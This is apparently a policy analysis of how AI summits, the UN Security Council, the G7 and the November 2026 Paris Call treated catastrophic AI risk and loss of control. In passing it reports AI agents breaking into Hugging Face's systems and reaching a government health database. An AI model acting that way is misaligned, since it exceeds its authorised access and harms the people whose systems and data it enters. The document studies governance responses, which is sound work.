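President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI and security on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video. According to Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), they included the heads of seven AI companies, leaders of eight other countries, the US treasury secretary, the UN and the OECD. The meeting followed up a June session in Evian between G7 leaders and company heads.

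The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the first list of signatories:

- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

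The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Few of the ten companies that signed work at the frontier. For instance, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is known for image models.

The signatories' main commitments were to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and to create a public repository for those results. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

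In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to set up ways of shutting down operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The governments recognised a need for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, even across borders.

Under the third, the signatories would share information about serious cyber incidents and AI control incidents, and develop rapid alerts. Governments would offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

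The declaration scores 3 for words without the interpretation that the Bletchley text needed. It scores 1 for work for now, because the signatories promised a framework and a repository but set no deadline or budget and did not decide who would run either. If the repository opens and covers severe risks, the work score should rise to 2.

It isn't clear who has joined since. The version on Government.nl, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. The nine countries it lists are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have copied the list of participants. Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening, so six is the safer number.

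The published versions also differ in one important word, "verification", which means one party checking that another has kept its promises. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version lists only the first three.

The signatories cited the September Call as part of the groundwork, and all but France of the first six governments had signed it. Comparing the two texts comes closest to testing what changed once companies joined.

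| Subject | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from AI systems themselves | Getting round safeguards and breaking into real systems | "Loss of control", by name |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Compliance with national safety standards; developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| International machinery | Explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information on incidents |
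| Shutdown | No specific measure | Developers to have ways of shutting down operations within their control |

The language about the danger became more explicit, while the demands for mandatory tests and a new institution became weaker. Companies may have resisted the stronger demands, as may France, which had not signed the Call. The drafts that could settle this are not public.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the 2025 appeal for international red lines, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. The Seoul commitments had at least required each company to set its own. The shutdown promise is also narrow, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files, and the developer cannot switch off those copies.

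### Knowledge of the danger or commercial interest

Companies may warn governments because they know more about the danger. They run the tests and see the failures first, often months before the public hears of a model. An outside government could not have known what OpenAI's agents did during training unless OpenAI or the victim reported it. If this is the reason, a forum that includes companies should discuss severe risk more often, because they bring evidence that diplomats lack.

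Rival companies' willingness to endorse a slowdown is some evidence that they are sincere. They compete for customers and investors, and a company that slows down alone loses both. Amodei, quoted by Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". If so, a company that truly fears its own product has good reason to ask governments for rules that also bind its competitors.

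But a company with no such fear might ask for the same rules. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Suppose a testing regime costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20 percent for one with $100 million. The smaller company may leave the market, and the larger one can then charge more.

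How much rules help the leading companies depends on their design. Belfield discusses rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small companies and leave the costs with the leaders. Such rules would do little to keep out a start-up, though they could still burden a close competitor. A general slowdown is more useful than these rules to whichever company is ahead.

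Karpf agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the AI race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country.

Others doubted that the companies would act. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission quoted by Stokel-Walker, said that technology companies had asked governments to work together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN. Google and xAI, two of the four companies that endorsed a slower pace in September, were not among the signatories in Paris two months later. Vice President JD Vance, meanwhile, said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are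 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

The Paris declaration partly supports both readings. It covers shutdown mechanisms during training, which make sense only if the signatories think a model could be dangerous before its release. But the signatories also wanted a "predictable regulatory framework" and legal certainty for companies' "economic development". They addressed the removal of safeguards from open-weight models while defending the benefits of such models, a position that suits Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face.

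A developer's motives matter less to whether a forum discusses catastrophic risk than to whether the developer can be trusted. A company that wants to burden its rivals has as much reason to talk about catastrophe as one that fears it. The difference is more likely to show in the rules each supports. A company acting on its knowledge of the danger should accept rules that burden it more than its competitors, and keep supporting them if it falls behind.

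### Companies without Washington's signature

The Paris declaration shows that governments and leading American developers can jointly name loss of control without the American government's signature. It is weaker evidence that the companies put the phrase there. Five of the six governments had signed the September Call without the companies, and Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero also signed, has pressed governments on the subject since 2023. The American government was also partly involved, since Bessent took part, and nobody has reported that it tried to stop the companies from signing.

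US government support seems to affect which companies sign. Under the White House accord of September, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding". Only two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in Paris. The other four may have disliked particular clauses, or seen little to gain from a text that their own government had not signed.

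The companies' signatures probably made the most difference to the promises. None of the six governments could order Anthropic or OpenAI to build a shutdown mechanism for a training run in the United States, but the companies could offer one, and did so in Paris. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer whom Stokel-Walker quotes, similarly said that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the race.

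## One summit series under four hosts

The AI summits are a better test of the explanations than a comparison between forums that differ in almost every way, because most of the governments that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The series has never had a charter or a permanent secretariat. The four summit texts should be much alike if a forum's lasting features determine its coverage, but should change with the host if the host's choice determines it.

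### The powers of the chair

Jonas Tallberg, who later helped map AI governance bodies, explained in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) why presiding countries often get more from negotiations than their size would suggest. Without a chair, talks easily fail because too many subjects compete for time and negotiators hide what they would settle for, so they can miss a deal that everybody would accept. Governments therefore let the chair manage the agenda and the drafts, and tell it in private where they could give way. The chair can use this control and information to help the group, to pursue its own interests, or both.

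Tallberg examined chairs in the European Union, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences. Their influence had limits, because a chair who needs everyone's consent can only choose among texts that all members prefer to no agreement.

The host of an AI summit also chooses the guests, which the chair of a standing body usually cannot do. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that hosts had set the agenda and decided whom to invite, and that each summit's focus had largely followed its host's national priorities. The memo was written before the Paris summit and drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits.

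| Summit | Host | Who adopted the main text | Wording closest to severe risk | Follow-up work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | A scientific report; further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks"; "evade human oversight" | Shared thresholds for severe risk; cooperation on testing |
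| Paris, Feb 2025 | France, with India as co-host | About 60 governments and organisations | "risks of AI to information integrity" | A platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | India | 88 countries and organisations at first, 92 later | "potential security aspects" | The Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Two months before the Bletchley summit, the British government published five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. It then drafted the declaration. Two weeks before the summit, a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) described a British draft already circulating among the guests. The draft mentioned "catastrophic harm" and particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the adopted declaration includes all three. Any government that disliked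 the phrase "catastrophic harm" therefore had to ask for its removal.

The language about control may have been harder to agree on. The UK government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the other countries did not have to approve, that participants had found "loss of control" particularly pressing. The declaration refers only to "issues of control". Britain may have softened the phrase to win signatures or proposed the milder version from the start.

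Britain also recorded that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. Many wanted governments to tackle bias, inequality and election interference at the same time. The declaration addressed these concerns with a list of ordinary harms and a paragraph on development. Britain and several partners also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. Underdal might have called the money a side-payment, although no participant is known to have signed because of it.

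On the second day Britain limited the most sensitive work, on testing new models, to a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the members as ten governments, the EU and ten AI companies or company divisions. The group agreed on government-led testing of new models. China was in the wider group that had signed the declaration's warning the day before, but it was not in this one.

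South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain and kept this arrangement. The same ten governments and the EU met at leaders' level, and Velasco and colleagues say the wider group was also the same as at Bletchley. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement lost Brazil, China and Ireland as signatories and gained Mexico and New Zealand. New Zealand also signed the Bletchley Declaration, almost a year after that summit.

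Safety was still at the top of the agenda in Seoul, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), but the hosts gave innovation and inclusivity equal weight in the title of the ministers' statement. The series had started to broaden before France took over. Ministers nevertheless became more explicit about severe risk, describing how a model might escape oversight and using some of the researchers' terms. This suggests that a summit can add development to its programme without dropping catastrophic risk.

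The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan to develop shared risk thresholds for the next summit as a main result of the Seoul meeting.

### Paris and the two refusals

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. During 2024 it planned for more than 90 countries to attend and drew up separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Companies' safety frameworks, which had been central in Seoul, came up at events in nearby hotels, and the *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on catastrophic risk and was plainly disappointed,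 but he mostly describes things that other delegates could have contradicted if he had got them wrong.

The Paris statement commended the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not repeat their warnings or mention the thresholds that 27 countries and the EU had planned to develop. The Safety Report continued under the new host because it had its own chair and staff, funded by Britain. No one was similarly responsible for the thresholds, and France did not take on the work.

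Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement. The British government said it declined because the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked governments that wanted burdensome regulation. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* similarly describes the American refusal as a warning that regulation could slow innovation. Many observers suspected that Washington also disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

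A warning about severe risk can't have caused the United States or Britain to refuse to sign, because the statement did not contain one. Britain in fact wanted the statement to say more about security. It may also have been reluctant to sign without the United States, though it did not give that as a reason.

American pressure could still have kept a warning out at an earlier stage. According to RUSI, the *Times* reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If so, it got only the first, since the statement was about AI "for People and the Planet" and listed several UN initiatives. France kept the two subjects it cared about and left out existential risk, which it had already made marginal in its own programme. This suggests France would have omitted existential risk anyway, but the *Times*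 report is second-hand and does not show what France had first proposed.

### New Delhi, from draft to signatures

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, gave three aims for the summit in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. Safety was one of the summit's seven themes. Singh said the risks of frontier models were still under discussion, but the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and the worst had not happened over the previous two years.

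Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safety, which had no company members. Its Indian chair, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, later defended its approach in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, an interview published by Carnegie India (Singh and Ravindran 2026). He argued that a tiny chance of extinction is the wrong way to start the conversation where governments hope to use AI for basic healthcare and education. He would rather encourage countries to use AI and work out the safeguards as they go. He also said that the co-chairs had disagreed only about mechanisms and wording, never about substance.

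This is unusually direct evidence that the choice was deliberate. Ravindran denies that India neglected safety and estimates that over 60 percent of the discussions dealt with safety, access, cross-border cooperation and related matters. That category is broad enough to include almost any meeting about AI in public services. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely absent from the leaders' public discussions.

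Two copies of the draft declaration show that governments changed little in the final days. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is a "revised" draft sent to member states' officials nine days before the meeting. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) followed on 13 February. The section on security is word for word the same in both drafts and in the text adopted by the AI Impact Summit (2026). Elsewhere, the changes only correct grammar and spelling.

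The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), an official announcement from December, shows some of the language India was using before then.

| Subject | Announcement, 9 December | Draft, 10 February | Adopted declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the theme | "Safe & Trusted AI" | "Secure and Trusted AI" | Unchanged |
| Shared tools | "AI Safety Commons" | "Trusted AI Commons" | Unchanged |
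| Dangers | Fairness, accountability and misuse | "the potential security aspects" | Unchanged |
| Remedies | Frameworks that are "scalable, enforceable" | "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" | Unchanged |

The first column comes from a conference announcement, so it shows how Indian officials described the work rather than what they asked other governments to sign. But DGA Group also reports that the name "AI Safety Commons" was dropped during the negotiations, and that "inclusivity", a theme of Prime Minister Modi's speech, is missing from the final text. Someone evidently disliked the word "safety", but neither the Council's papers nor DGA Group's account identifies who.

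Negotiators therefore seem to have removed only a mild word. Even in December, when Indian officials still spoke of safety, they were worried about unfair and unaccountable systems. "Misuse" could have covered weapons, but they did not say so. The Council's copy is a revision, so a version from before 10 February might have contained a stronger sentence. But the record does not show anyone proposing a warning about catastrophe in New Delhi, so the lack of one does not appear to be the result of a veto.

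The United States had not signed in Paris, but it signed in New Delhi. The New Delhi text avoids much of what the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris. It does not mention the UN or existential risk, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does cover the third subject of the reported objections, AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. The omissions and the repeated use of "voluntary" make American influence more plausible in New Delhi than in Paris.

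India also put great weight on the number of signatures. It delayed the declaration's release to "maximise" them, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. On 21 February, the day after the summit closed, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave a total of 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. An official copy with 89 names includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The total later reached 92.

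India had settled the mild wording on security by 10 February, when the list of endorsing countries still consisted of the placeholders A, B and C, so the delay did not produce that wording. India could still have written the draft in the hope that many countries would endorse it.

### Four readings of the shift

The series had no charter or permanent secretariat in either 2023 or 2026, so a change in its founding terms or staff cannot have caused the drop from 3 to 1 for words. The lack of both did make the change easier, because nothing obliged France to continue what Britain and South Korea had begun.

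Four other explanations are harder to separate. The host may have preferred another subject. A wider membership may have made it harder to agree on a grave warning. The new American administration may have discouraged such a warning. Or governments may have deliberately divided the work, with the summits handling some subjects and the UN others.

| Step | Host | Membership | US administration | Score for words |
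|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | South Korea joined Britain | Nearly the same | Biden throughout | 3 to 3 |
| Seoul to Paris | France, with India | Much wider | Biden to Trump | 3 to 1 |
| Paris to New Delhi | India alone | Wider again | Trump throughout | 1 to 1 |

The score fell only once, between Seoul and Paris, but the host, the membership and the American administration all changed in those nine months, so it is hard to isolate the host's effect. The other two transitions don't help much because the hosts overlapped. Britain stayed on as co-host in Seoul, and India, the next host, had co-hosted in Paris.

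France had chosen the summit's new name and wider programme in 2024, before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the new administration can't explain why France made safety a minor topic. But it could have affected the summit statement, which governments finished three weeks after the inauguration, and the French may have adjusted their plans after the American election. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Paris summit was partly an adaptation to the new politics.

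The effect of membership is hard to separate from the host's choice, because the host sends the invitations. France and India both wanted large summits, and a broad, mild text suits a large summit, so the wider membership may be how the host's preference took effect. Wider membership seems unlikely to explain the milder texts on its own, because Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm did not come only from rich democracies. Kenya, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines were all there.

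A division of labour with the UN is the weakest of the four explanations for why the summits dropped severe risk. RUSI describes Bletchley's narrow focus on extreme risks as a complement to work on AI's wider social effects at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere. Under that division, the summits would have kept frontier risk and left development to the UN, but in Paris and New Delhi they did the reverse. The UN created its scientific panel and dialogue only in August 2025, six months after Paris. In New Delhi the EU reportedly withheld support from some initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN work, which suggests that no division had been agreed. Work on severe risk had moved to the safety institutes and the Safety Report, but no government has said that this was why the summits dropped the subject.

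The host's preference fits the sequence of summits best, but doesn't explain where that preference came from. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes each summit as a struggle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry. France and India both used their summits to attract investment, and a host that wants companies to build data centres has little reason to begin with the dangers of their products. Nidhi Singh (2026) attributes the change to a more principled motive. In her view, New Delhi established development as a legitimate basis for cooperation on AI in its own right, rather than a topic to discuss after safety.

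A host's preference can also change. In November 2026 France, still under Macron, gathered a much smaller group whose declaration named loss of control. A fixed French aversion to the subject can't explain both this declaration and the text from France's earlier summit. The size of the meeting, the companies among the signatories and the incidents of that summer may all have mattered.

### Proposals to fix the scope

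Velasco and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers from China, want to take some of this power away from the host. In a memo they re-released in January 2026, before the New Delhi summit, they propose that the series always cover the governance of advanced AI and that each summit have two tracks.

The first track would cover advanced AI. Membership would depend on criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers and expertise. The suggested list of 15 countries and the EU combines the leaders' group from Bletchley and Seoul with China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies could attend as observers. A committee of members would set the agenda over several years. The second track would be open to many more countries and cover AI's public benefits, and the host could choose the topics.

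To keep the series on course, a small team would stay in place from one summit to the next, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. Members would choose hosts two years ahead by voting on competing bids, rotating between regions where possible. Officials would also meet between the annual summits to check on earlier promises. Under this arrangement, someone would have been responsible for Seoul's thresholds when France took over as host.

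The paper acknowledges the main objections, which are that a selective first track could look like a rich countries' club and that the criteria for joining would be hard to agree. Freedom over the programme also helps persuade a president or prime minister to put time and prestige into hosting. Velasco told Transformer that an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with countries that have no advanced AI. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, complained in the same article that discussions of AI safety had left out the expertise and circumstances of the global South. A closed track would make this exclusion worse unless some of those countries belonged to it.

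The plan might not have changed the texts in Paris or New Delhi. Each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces. France, India and Switzerland would have planned the New Delhi summit together as the three hosts, and France and India had already chosen broad programmes. The committee would be a stronger check, but the United States and China would both sit on it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from Paris that trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because mixing extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. He wanted separate channels for security risks, with technical experts closely involved and a focus narrow enough for Washington to accept. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that the series was still worth keeping, because governments would be glad to have a meeting already scheduled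 if something went badly wrong in a few years.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government published its outline on 12 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a month before the September calls to slow down. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using AI reliably and responsibly, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will carry out the plans. The government expects to spend about six million francs and says that sponsors must have no influence.

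Declarations that follow this outline would probably score 1 for words. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, said in July that Switzerland wanted to stress the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and to connect rule-making better with science and practical uses. Speaking for a coalition of about 40 governments, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. But the Swiss could still include severe risk under "trust", and Switzerland joined the warnings at both Bletchley and Seoul.

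Ravindran hopes that the Geneva summit will keep the New Delhi summit's attention to the global South and commit more money to carrying out what governments agree. His own group had not secured enough money to develop new tools for the Trusted AI Commons, so the Commons will begin as a collection of existing tools. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, according to DGA Group.

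## The Security Council and the G7 before and after the incidents of 2026

Between the Seoul and Paris AI summits, the host changed, the guest list grew and a new American administration took office, so it is hard to tell which of these made the texts milder. Much less changed at the UN Security Council and the G7 between 2025 and 2026. Both kept their decision rules and mandates, the G7 kept the same members, the Council kept the same permanent members, and Donald Trump was president throughout. Yet in September 2026 the Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, and in October France, as chair of the G7, issued a statement that named loss of control. The features that stayed the same can't explain these changes on their own.

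### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some problems and leave others alone for years. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport, and concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Occasionally they come together briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window, and people who already have a proposal can get a hearing for it.

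A striking event, such as a plane crash, can open a window, but Kingdon thought it rarely does so alone. It has more effect if it confirms a worry that officials already have, or if several similar events happen in succession. The window closes when the event leaves the news, when nobody has a workable proposal, or when officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon also distinguished getting officials' attention, which a disaster can do almost overnight, from getting a decision, which also requires a proposal that enough people will accept.

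Several events in 2026 could have created an opportunity for international forums to take up catastrophic AI risk. Frontier models gained new capabilities for cyberattacks. In June, an American government order led Anthropic to suspend two models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. These events confirmed warnings about AI agents that scientists had been giving governments since 2023.

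### Four meetings of the Security Council

Five of the Council's fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The other ten serve for two years, and half of them leave each January. A different member presides each month and usually picks a subject or two for discussion. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI and the United States the second, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Members had also discussed AI at informal meetings, including one on hate speech and disinformation that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

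| Meeting | Convener | Purpose | Briefers | Gravest danger that a briefer named | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | First formal discussion of AI | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Human extinction | None |
| December 2024 | United States | AI in international peace and security | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Yann LeCun of Meta | AI combined with nuclear weapons | None |
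| September 2025 | South Korea | Maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | Loss of human control | None |
| September 2026 | France | Risks of frontier AI | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clement Delangue of Hugging Face | Loss of control; a risk to all humanity | None known |

The Security Council heard that AI could cause human extinction in July 2023, long before the incidents. Zeng told members that both near-term and long-term AI carried this risk, and that nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humans". Clark warned that a system that helps people understand biology could also help them build biological weapons. The United Nations' meeting summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, also records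 that Mozambique's minister spoke of potentially catastrophic outcomes. Most other members talked about disinformation, autonomous weapons and the use of AI in peacekeeping.

Seventeen months later, the warnings were milder. The United States, still under President Biden, had made AI the United Nations Security Council's "signature event" for December. LeCun, one of the briefers, told members there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed "any existential risk". Guterres was more worried, but mainly about weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken mentioned cyberattacks, repressive governments and the new network of safety institutes. The same administration had joined the warnings in Seoul that May, so its general view of the risk doesn't explain its choice of subject or briefers.

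South Korea's debate in September 2025 was broader still. Its published aims, in a United Nations transcript, covered generative models, systems that support military decisions, and weapons. Bengio raised loss of control, but other speakers spent much more time on drones, African access to computing power and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The American delegate said that ideological fixations, including "so-called 'existential risks'", endanger progress.

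How grave the warnings were therefore depended heavily on whom the convener invited, and did not rise steadily as AI improved. Severe risk had earlier been one briefer's concern, but in 2026 the convener made it the subject of the whole meeting. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

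Altman told Council members that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). According to Xinhua, he said companies should build a system only with strong evidence that people could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which he presented as a narrow agreement that every country could support. He also proposed ways for states to check what frontier models can do. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full records of what their agents had done. The Council therefore had several proposals to work with, none of them far-fetched by the standards of arms control.

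### A late addition to the calendar

The timing of the French meeting is some of the best evidence for Kingdon's explanation. South Korea had announced its 2025 debate at the start of its presidency, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*. France did not announce its meeting at the start of its own presidency a year later. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, listed three thematic meetings for the month, none of them about the safety of frontier AI (United Nations, 2026). One was an informal dialogue with Latvia about using AI to resolve conflicts, for example by monitoring ceasefires, and the other two concerned terrorism and refugees.

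On 14 September, a French diplomatic source told reporters that the Council should meet on AI and security the following week. The source described AI as a possible existential threat and noted that several company heads had also voiced concerns, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). Amodei had published his call for a slower pace two days earlier.

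This suggests that the July break-in was not enough by itself. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, had responded to the summer's incidents in late August by calling for an AI "discipline" of tests before release, monitoring afterwards and shared information about serious incidents. So France had a concern and a proposal before it presented its September programme, but it announced a meeting only after the companies' own leaders had spoken out. In Kingdon's terms, the executives changed the politics around a problem that the incidents had already revealed.

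There are two reasons for caution. Programmes for the General Assembly's high-level week are often not settled until late, and on 1 September France may already have been planning the meeting privately. The Australian disclosure came on the day of the meeting, so it can't have prompted the meeting, although it must have made the subject harder to dismiss.

### The G7 from Kananaskis to October 2026

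Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, and the leaders issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity* at Kananaskis that June. It focused on helping governments and smaller companies adopt AI and on the energy AI would need. The statement scores 1 for words because the leaders wanted AI to be secure and trustworthy but named no severe harm.

The G7 scored 3 in 2023 because of the code of conduct issued with the leaders' statement. The leaders at Kananaskis could have attached something similar, but they focused on AI adoption. The G7 had the same seven members and still decided by consensus.

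France took over the G7 presidency for 2026. In May its digital minister hosted the other members' digital ministers in Paris, where they adopted a declaration on safe AI, AI for economic growth, digital resilience, and a safer internet for young people. The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June and held a session with the heads of AI companies.

In their statement on the world economy, the G7 leaders noted the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and potential risks with financial supervisors and technology companies, and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported, also scores 1 for words. The leaders saw that something important had changed, but they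 treated it as a danger to banks and computer networks.

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with AI security as one of only two subjects. Akinai reports that France, in the chair's statement, divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to "loss of control" scenarios. The second was malicious use, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release.

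| G7 text | Chair | Type of text | Main concern about advanced AI | Score for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Japan | Issued with a leaders' statement | Weapons; models copying themselves | 3 |
| *AI for Prosperity*, June 2025 | Canada | Leaders' statement | Adoption and energy | 1 |
| Evian statement, June 2026 | France | Leaders' statement | Finance and cybersecurity | 1 |
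| Digital ministers, October 2026 | France | Chair's statement | Loss of control; weapons; cyberattacks | Not scored; would be 3 |

Comparing June with October 2026 is more useful than comparing 2025 with 2026, because France chaired both times and the members and the American administration were the same. The summer's agent incidents and the executives' warnings came in between. Some of the graver language may still reflect who was in the meeting, because finance officials have a large part in a leaders' text on the economy, while digital ministers deal with AI every week.

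The G7 foreign ministers (2026) met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, as President Macron was gathering governments and companies for the Paris declaration on AI. They opened their own declaration with Ukraine, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. Wars take up much of a foreign minister's time, so their text is a poor guide to whether there was still an opportunity for international action on AI.

### Was it the incidents or France?

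France chaired the G7 all year and the Security Council in September, and the French source said that France would use the two positions together. The two forums are therefore closer to one case than two, because both would have changed if France alone had changed its mind.

France had changed its language. According to the UN's summaries of the Council's meetings on AI, French speakers emphasised peacekeeping, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons in 2023, and the coming Paris summit and the monitoring of sanctions in 2024. In 2025 the French delegate hailed AI as "the major technological revolution of our century". A year later Barrot said that developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, according to Xinhua. The summaries reduce long speeches to a few lines, so earlier speakers may have said more about risk. But the change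 fits the rest of the French record, since in February 2025 France had hosted the summit that sidelined safety.

If the incidents caused the change in French policy, that change is not a separate explanation. Barrot cited the incidents, and France had the same president before and after them. But France may have had other motives, such as wanting influence over an industry that American companies dominate, or wanting a success for the G7 in a difficult year. It might then have used the incidents to justify something it already wanted.

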